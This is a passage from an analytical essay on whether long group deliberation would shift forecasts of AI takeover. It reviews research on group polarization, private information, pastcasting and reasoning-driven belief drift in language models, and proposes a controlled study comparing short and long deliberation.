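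If deliberation succeeded, this formula would have little to correct. Once members have shared and understood everything they know, each person's estimate already reflects the whole group's information, so pushing the average further would count that information twice.

### If two distant groups agreed

When people start far apart, the forecast they would settle on depends heavily on how they average their views. If the sceptics at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20% met at the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the two odds multiplied together), they would agree on about 1.7%, compared with about 10% if they met at the simple average.

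If the two sides had agreed on 1.7%, each side's odds would have changed by a factor of about 14. Agreement on any other figure would have moved one side further. So to reach any agreement, at least one side would have had to move far, whichever side was right.

The single number that Lifland asks for might still not move far. Suppose half the group starts at 20% and half at the sceptics' 0.12%. If the group reports its average, it starts at 10%. Agreeing on 1.7% would then lower its odds only about sixfold, and agreeing on 20% would only about double them, though agreeing on 0.12% would lower them about 90-fold. If the group reports the geometric mean instead, it starts at 1.7%, and agreeing on either side's figure would be a far move. Lifland left the method of averaging open, so whether the same change of minds counts as far could depend on the method chosen.

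Neither kind of average predicts the figure such a group would agree on. If only one side has made a mistake, the members should end up close to the other side's figure. If both have, the right answer may be outside the range between their figures.

### What discussion does to ordinary groups

Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, argues that deliberation tends to move groups further in the direction they already leaned, rather than to the moderate compromise people often expect. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Psychologists call this group polarization, even though the members' views may end up closer together.

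Research on group polarization began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*. Psychologists first called the effect the "risky shift", but later found that groups could also become more cautious. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of earlier studies confirmed the general effect. It extends beyond political opinions. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers 11 experiments, mostly in West Germany, some of which asked groups to estimate probabilities.

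In 1976 the psychologists David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed two main explanations for group polarization. One is that a group that leans one way will raise more arguments for that side, so its members hear new reasons to believe what they already believed. The other is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and want to be at least as far in the approved direction. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* (2007), Sunstein, a legal scholar, attributes polarization to a combination of pooled information and peer pressure.

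Repetition also seems to contribute. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially when group members repeated each other's arguments. If members mistake repetition for independent support, they may make the same error as someone who extremizes shared information. An argument that should move a person from 10% to 35% would take her to 72% if she counted it twice and to 93% if she counted it three times.

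Groups with two opposed camps can converge more than they polarize. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates discussed topics in groups made up of opposing subgroups. The subgroups moved a long way towards each other, and polarization was small by comparison. They converged less on more popular topics, presumably because people had already heard the arguments. This may help explain why the AI sceptics and the concerned group barely converged, since most of them already knew the subject well.

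If these results carry over, the final estimate would depend partly on who takes part. A mostly worried group might drift upwards and a mostly sceptical one downwards. We can't tell which to expect from the starting number, because people at 35% might see themselves as unusually worried or unusually calm, depending on whom they compared themselves with. Personal involvement could strengthen the drift. According to a summary by the publisher EBSCO, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that polarization is likely when a subject matters to the people discussing it.

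### Getting private facts onto the table

A group can also fail because its members do not say what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of students choosing between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the candidate whom the full information favoured. When the researchers spread the facts in that candidate's favour among the members, so that each person saw a misleading selection, most groups chose someone else, even though they still had all the facts between them. They talked mostly about what everybody already knew.

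Part of the reason is chance. If four people know a fact, any of them can bring it up, but if only one person knows it, she has to see why it matters and say so. In a group discussing AI takeover, she might be an engineer who once watched a safety test go wrong and thought little of it. With 1,000 years to talk, she would probably mention it eventually, but by then the others might have settled on a view that made it seem unimportant.

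Several methods are meant to keep the benefits of discussion with fewer of these problems. One is the Delphi panel, which Aumann mentions as a practical way to reconcile probabilities. Members give estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and they answer again. Members can't defer to a senior colleague if they don't know which answer is hers, and they can change their minds without embarrassment. But they can still see where most of the panel stands, and some may move towards the majority just to fit in.

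The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls bring together a sample of the public and give them briefing materials with competing claims on each issue. Sunstein (2000) notes that these groups do not systematically polarize, and attributes this to the materials. A similar approach might help with AI takeover if the sceptics and the concerned group each wrote half of the briefing. They would not easily agree on how to fit the halves together, because they disagree about which claims need special evidence.

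Teams of forecasters have also done well on short-range questions. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute their team's accuracy to finding talented people, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, grouping the best in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms. So discussion can improve forecasts, but these teams' questions also resolved, which let the organisers see who was accurate and adjust their methods. A group forecasting AI takeover could select members by their past records, but would never find out whether its own methods worked.

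### What 1,000 years would add

With more time, the members could find errors, share facts that only some of them know, and learn each other's subjects properly. A sceptic who spent 80 hours on the 2023 project could instead spend 20 years becoming an expert on AI alignment, and an alignment researcher could spend 20 years studying how governments respond to disasters. The experiments on group discussion gave members no comparable chance to learn.

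But the group would also have far longer to repeat itself. Someone who stated her view once a week would state it 52,000 times over a thousand years. Friendships, rivalries and reputations would last for centuries, and a member who had defended a forecast of 2% for 300 years would find it hard to admit that she had been wrong from the start. A mistaken method could become a tradition, because the people who taught it would never see an outcome that proved them wrong.

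The group could also lose its dissenters. Sunstein (2019) explains in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that groups can polarize further over time because members who dislike the group's direction leave. Nobody can leave Lifland's room, but people can stop contributing, as some did in the 2022 tournament after only a few months. Suppose 70 members are at 20% and 30 are at 70%, for an average of 35%. If the 30 stopped reporting estimates, the average would fall to 20% even though nobody had changed their mind.

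Lifland could reply that he was describing an ideal process, which by definition lacks these faults. But the more we idealise the members, the less we can learn about them from real groups, and the harder it is to justify any prediction of where they would end up. If we treat the 100 people more like real people, they would need some protection from each other's influence.

### Separate rooms and secret ballots

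Dividing the members into independent subgroups would probably be the most useful protection, for example ten rooms of ten people who have no contact for the first few centuries. Suppose every room starts at 35%, and by the end the members of seven rooms agree on 5% and the members of the other three agree on 99%. Every room has moved far and reached complete agreement, but the average across the rooms is about 33%. An observer with no reason to trust one room more than another should hardly change her estimate.

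If all ten rooms reached 5%, that would be much better evidence, especially if they got there by different arguments. It would still not be conclusive, because people who have read the same books can make the same mistake in separate rooms. The organisers could also vary the mix of sceptics and worried people to see how much it affects the forecasts. If rooms with more sceptics always ended low and rooms with more worried people always ended high, the discussion would mostly be amplifying the members' initial views. It would be more impressive if a room of worried people ended low because of an argument they had not expected to find.

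Other safeguards are easier to add. Members could record their estimates before each discussion and vote in secret, so that a gap between public and private figures would reveal pressure to conform. They could take turns arguing for the minority view. When the rooms finally exchanged arguments, they could do it in writing, without saying how many people accepted each one.

The organisers could also keep 20 members out of the discussion until the end, then have them read the arguments without knowing which side had won. If a good argument moved the group from 35% to 5%, it should move these reserves most of the way once they studied it. But people can find bad arguments persuasive, so some reserves should receive a version with a serious error inserted. If that version persuaded them as much as the original persuaded the others, the reserves' agreement would be weak evidence that the original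 argument was good.

### Did insight or pressure produce the estimate?

An observer could not tell from the estimates alone whether a group had reasoned well or given in to pressure. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite exchange of figures, however erratic, could have come from two perfectly rational people, unless one claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. So neither a sudden jump nor a calm consensus shows which happened. Under Augenblick and Rabin's equality, forecasts that swing back and forth too much are grounds for suspicion, but the evidence is only probabilistic.

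An estimate more extreme than any member's starting figure doesn't prove that the group pressured its members, since they can reach one by honestly pooling what they know. An observer has to look at their reasons. She could ask which step of the argument changed, who noticed the problem, and whether people who had wanted the opposite conclusion now accept it. She could also check whether the estimate moves when someone finds a flaw in the main argument. If the members stay at 0.1%, their estimate probably didn't depend on that argument.

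She could also check whether their reasons are strong enough to justify their forecast. If finding a flaw in the argument would return the members to 35%, for instance, they can justify 0.1% only if they can explain why the chance of a flaw is below 0.3%.

It would also help to know whether people were persuaded by the argument or deferred to the most senior person. By Bethe's account, Teller and Oppenheimer accepted his calculation about whether a bomb could ignite the air while the more senior Compton kept worrying, which suggests they were not simply deferring to rank.

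## Can the experiment be run with the evidence held fixed?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants kept receiving news while they argued, so it was hard to separate the effect of their thinking from the effect of the news. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same evidence and varying only how much they think about it. Researchers have run experiments close to this, mostly with language models and with questions that resolve within months.

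### Forecasting the past

In pastcasting, people forecast past events whose outcomes they don't know, using only information from before a chosen date. *Introducing Pastcasting* describes an app for this, with a search engine that filters out pages published after that date. According to *Quantified Intuitions*, the app's questions come from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open.

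Past questions suit controlled experiments. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, points out that the news, the questions and the rival entrants keep changing in live tournaments, so nobody can rerun last quarter with a different method. With past questions, an experimenter could give two groups the same documents, allow one an hour and the other a month, and score each group's forecasts as soon as it finishes. But the app is a practice tool and does not make that comparison.

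Some experiments have come closer to this by giving people the same background materials and then letting them talk. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites two (Hanea et al., 2021; Fraser et al., 2023) in which discussion improved experts' calibration, or how well their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes others in which small groups answered questions such as how many countries there are in the Southern Hemisphere. Averaging the groups' agreed answers worked better than averaging the guesses of a large independent crowd. Some of these gains may have come from members sharing facts that the others didn't know, which Lifland's rule also allows.

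A person thinking alone can't learn facts from other people. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess quantities, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The second guesses were slightly less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. So a single guess doesn't use everything a person knows, but a later guess isn't necessarily more accurate than an earlier one.

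*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) mentions earlier research in which people with more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same. If a group moved from 35% to 5% over several centuries, this effect might be part of the reason.

### Do a model's beliefs drift as it reasons?

An experimenter can control conditions much more tightly with language models than with people. They can switch off search, ask the same question hundreds of times, and set how long the model reasons before it answers.

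If a reasoner obeys conservation of expected evidence, her changes of belief should average zero, whatever she believes at the start. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models meet this standard. They had a second model read each chain of reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, before and after each step. They then fitted a straight line across many questions:

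change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model's reasoning tends to favour its initial belief.

The six models answered forecasting questions, opinion questions from an online debating forum, and questions about whether a conference would accept a paper. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It was positive in all 18 forecasting combinations and statistically distinguishable from zero in 15 of them. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

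The average M for forecasting was 0.037. At that rate, the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% grows by about 2.2 percentage points in one step. If this continued for ten steps, the gap would grow from 60 points to about 86 without any new information. Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain this, because an error that makes the starting belief look too high also makes the next change look too low, which pushes M down.

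The combinations with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the forecasting tests, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 when M was zero and worse than 0.25 when M was 0.04. This is a correlation, but it remained when He and colleagues controlled for the model, the instructions and the type of question.

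A positive M shows that models' forecasts can move steadily in a direction an outsider could have predicted, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to learn from the final forecasts. It does not prove that forecasts became extreme. If the constant is negative enough, every forecast falls, and the high ones fall more slowly.

Debate may help. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, M was negative in 12 of 18 combinations and not distinguishable from zero in any of them. But the debate scores were much noisier, so some drift could have gone unnoticed.

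### Does longer reasoning make models too confident?

Other researchers have varied the length of reasoning directly, and their results conflict. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident climate scientists were in statements from United Nations climate reports. With a larger thinking budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence more. Search raised the best accuracy from 49% to 89%, but the reports print the confidence level after each statement, so the models may simply have found the answers. The gain therefore may not show that evidence matters far more than reasoning.

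*Reasoning about Uncertainty* also found that deeper reasoning made models more confident in their mistakes. But that analysis used only questions that the models got wrong at every setting, so any increase in confidence was bound to look bad. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model may settle on an answer early, write mostly in support of it, and become more confident as that support accumulates. Its proof assumes that the model never abandons its first answer, so it doesn't cover long reasoning in which the model changes its answer. On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found instead that longer reasoning made models more cautious.

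None of these four works tested forecasts of events. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models received background material with each question and forecast a quantity as a range. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's ranges that contained the true value from about 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 hardly improved. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested nine reasoning models on numerical estimates and found that the choice of model mattered more than reasoning effort. Effort had a significant effect for only four of the models, and not always in the same direction.

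In a larger test, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave models an archive of news articles and 330 questions about early 2026. GPT-5.5 became more accurate at higher reasoning effort, but the highest of its five settings was no better than the second highest. It also made many more searches and other tool calls at high effort, so the gain did not come from thought alone. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) varied GPT-5.4's effort on 90 prediction-market questions, but the number of searches varied there too.

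Extra thought can help only if the answer depends on something the forecaster already has. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) examined cases where four models did much worse than a betting market. One of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was told how the questions had turned out and asked what had gone wrong. In its diagnosis, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. In one misreading, the models had read that traffic limits allowed at most 226 ships through the Panama Canal in a week, and the question was whether more than 225 would pass. Three of them put the chance between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. A little more thought about the same text should have moved those forecasts by about a factor of ten or more in odds. But such cases were a minority, and Gemini was partly judging its own forecasts.

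### Groups of models

Schneider and Schramm tested deliberation on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Three models forecast each question separately, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one model. The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the group gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

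| Group | Background facts | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

The second row is the closest to deliberation without new evidence. The improvement is like raising the probability of the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%, and it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Calibration did not clearly change in either direction, so deliberation did not obviously make the groups overconfident.

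Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues got a stronger result with three small models that forecast 44 outcomes at the 2026 football World Cup. The models could not search, and their training data ended before the draw for the tournament. After short discussions, the average of four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events, and about as accurate as a betting market. But the favourites won 35 times, so groups would have scored better just by becoming more confident in favourites. The improvement may therefore have come from more extreme forecasts rather than more insight. One of the three models, working alone, did better than the groups.

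Deliberation also did not help groups of identical models in two other experiments by the same team, on counting objects in photographs and judging scientific papers. Different models presumably make different mistakes, so they can correct each other.

Goel and colleagues found that agreement can arise without any gain in accuracy. They ran three copies of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, that could see only the group's current average. The copies converged, even though the scoring rewarded them for differing from the average in informative ways. Copies that ran separately drifted apart but were about as accurate, so the agreement came more from seeing the average than from the strength of the evidence.

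### Leaks from the future

Experiments with past questions fail if the answers leak in. Limiting a search engine to old pages does not prevent this, because websites update old pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and found that the filter let through the answer itself for 41% of them. A model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that leaked badly. An experimenter could easily mistake an improvement that large for the benefit of longer research.

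Search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves are unaltered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, returns articles about conflict in the Middle East, apparently because the search engine's ranking reflects what happened on that date in 2023.

Better filters reduce the problem. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 1.37% of the search results that passed its filter stated a fact from after the cutoff. But if leaks were independent, a forecaster who read 50 results would still have about an even chance of seeing at least one later fact, though not necessarily the answer.

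A safer method is to save the evidence while the questions are still open. Every two days, Tao and colleagues stored what four search services returned for 150 questions, then gave models the saved results after the outcomes were known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that fixed collections leave out relevant evidence that nobody thought to collect. That matters for testing research skills, but an experiment on what thinking adds needs a fixed collection.

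A forecaster may also remember the outcome. People can't forget on request, so pastcasting with people has to favour obscure events. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models by training them only on old text. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve models whose training data stops in successive years from 2013 to 2024, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a much earlier cutoff. A model with such an early cutoff could in principle forecast events 25 or 50 years ahead and be scored immediately, whereas a person would have to wait decades.

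For now, these models are too weak to deliberate well. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Those in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion and perform nearly as well as ordinary models of similar size, but models that small are still far behind the leading systems. Collections of old text also contain some modern text. A model supposedly trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

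### How far short questions can stand in for takeover

The questions in *ForecastGym* close within two weeks and those in *FutureSim* within about three months, while takeover forecasts usually cover decades. Facts about next week's football match or interest rate decision already exist in some form, but many of the decisions that will affect whether a takeover happens have not been made. Deliberation might therefore remove more uncertainty from short-term questions. It might also remove less, because traders and journalists have already thought hard about next week's events, and few people have worked through every argument about takeover.

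Tao and colleagues left out questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, because they wanted uncertain ones. That is sensible for comparing models, but it removes many of the cases in which an extreme forecast would be right. Results on the remaining questions therefore can't show how often long deliberation would justify a forecast of 1% or 99%.

### A feasible study

Using unresolved questions would remove most of the danger of leaks. The organisers would assemble a dossier, freeze it, and finish the deliberation before any answers were known. They could recruit 144 people in 24 groups of six, each with two superforecasters, two AI specialists and two capable newcomers. Everyone would spend ten days without phones or internet access.

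The organisers would then randomly assign half of the groups to four hours of deliberation and the other half to 60 hours. Members of the four-hour groups would spend the rest of the ten days on unrelated paid work and also give their final forecasts on the last day. Both halves would be cut off from the news for the same length of time, and only the amount of deliberation would differ. The groups would have no contact with each other.

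Each person would estimate the probability of AI takeover by 2100, under one fixed definition, and make forecasts on 60 questions about AI capabilities, regulation and company behaviour that resolve within three years. Some of the 60 should have outcomes that look nearly certain, so that extreme forecasts have a fair chance of being right. Members would record their reason each time they changed a forecast. Coders who did not know how long the member's group had deliberated would then classify each reason as a new argument, a fact from another member, a corrected mistake or deference to someone else.

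Half of the groups in each arm would first see MacAskill's 3%, and the other half Soares's 77%, to test whether people can move away from a starting figure. In one of the *FutureSim* experiments, five models began with a weak model's forecasts. After three simulated months, all five still scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts, although they had evidence that they were doing badly. If the "3%" groups were still far below the "77%" groups after 60 hours of deliberation, the lack of movement would suggest anchoring, not irreducible uncertainty.

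Language models could do the same task much more cheaply. Hundreds of groups of different models could work from the dossier, without search and with randomly assigned amounts of reasoning. They would be most useful on the 60 resolvable questions. On takeover itself, they may repeat estimates from their training data, and the companies that made them may have shaped their answers about AI risk.

With 12 human groups in each arm, the study could detect only large effects. If the natural logarithm of the groups' final odds had a standard deviation of 1 within each arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms would be a factor of about 2.3 in odds. The study could then clearly detect a shared tenfold shift, but not a doubling.

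The resolvable questions would show whether added confidence was justified. Suppose long deliberation moved a set of forecasts from 70% to 90%. If 90% of those events happened, the average Brier score would improve from 0.13 to 0.09. If only 70% happened, the score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.25. Better scores on these questions would make a similar move on takeover more believable, though they would not prove it right.

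### Which results would favour Kiely or Lifland?

| Takeover forecasts after 60 hours | What the result would favour |
|---|---|
| Nearly all groups end close together, at least tenfold in odds from the four-hour groups, and cite new arguments | Kiely, strongly if the figure is below 1% or above 99% |
| Groups that saw 3% and groups that saw 77% both end at a middling figure, close to the four-hour groups | Lifland |
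| Groups move far, but in different directions | Neither, since the destination depends on the group |
| Groups stay near whichever figure they saw first | Neither, since the cause is probably anchoring |

In the third case, the organisers could use the recorded reasons to see why the forecasts differed. If the groups had found different arguments, the organisers could share them among the groups and see whether the forecasts converged. If the groups had all found the same arguments but weighed them differently, more time might not help.

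The study could support Kiely more easily than it could refute him. A large, shared move after 60 hours would show that argument can shift forecasts a long way, but a small move might only mean that 60 hours is too short. Recording private forecasts every 20 hours would help a little. If the odds changed by a factor of 2 in the first 20 hours, about 1.4 in the next 20 and about 1.2 in the last 20, and the pattern continued, the total change would never exceed a factor of 4. That would favour Lifland, but an argument in year 300 could still break the pattern.
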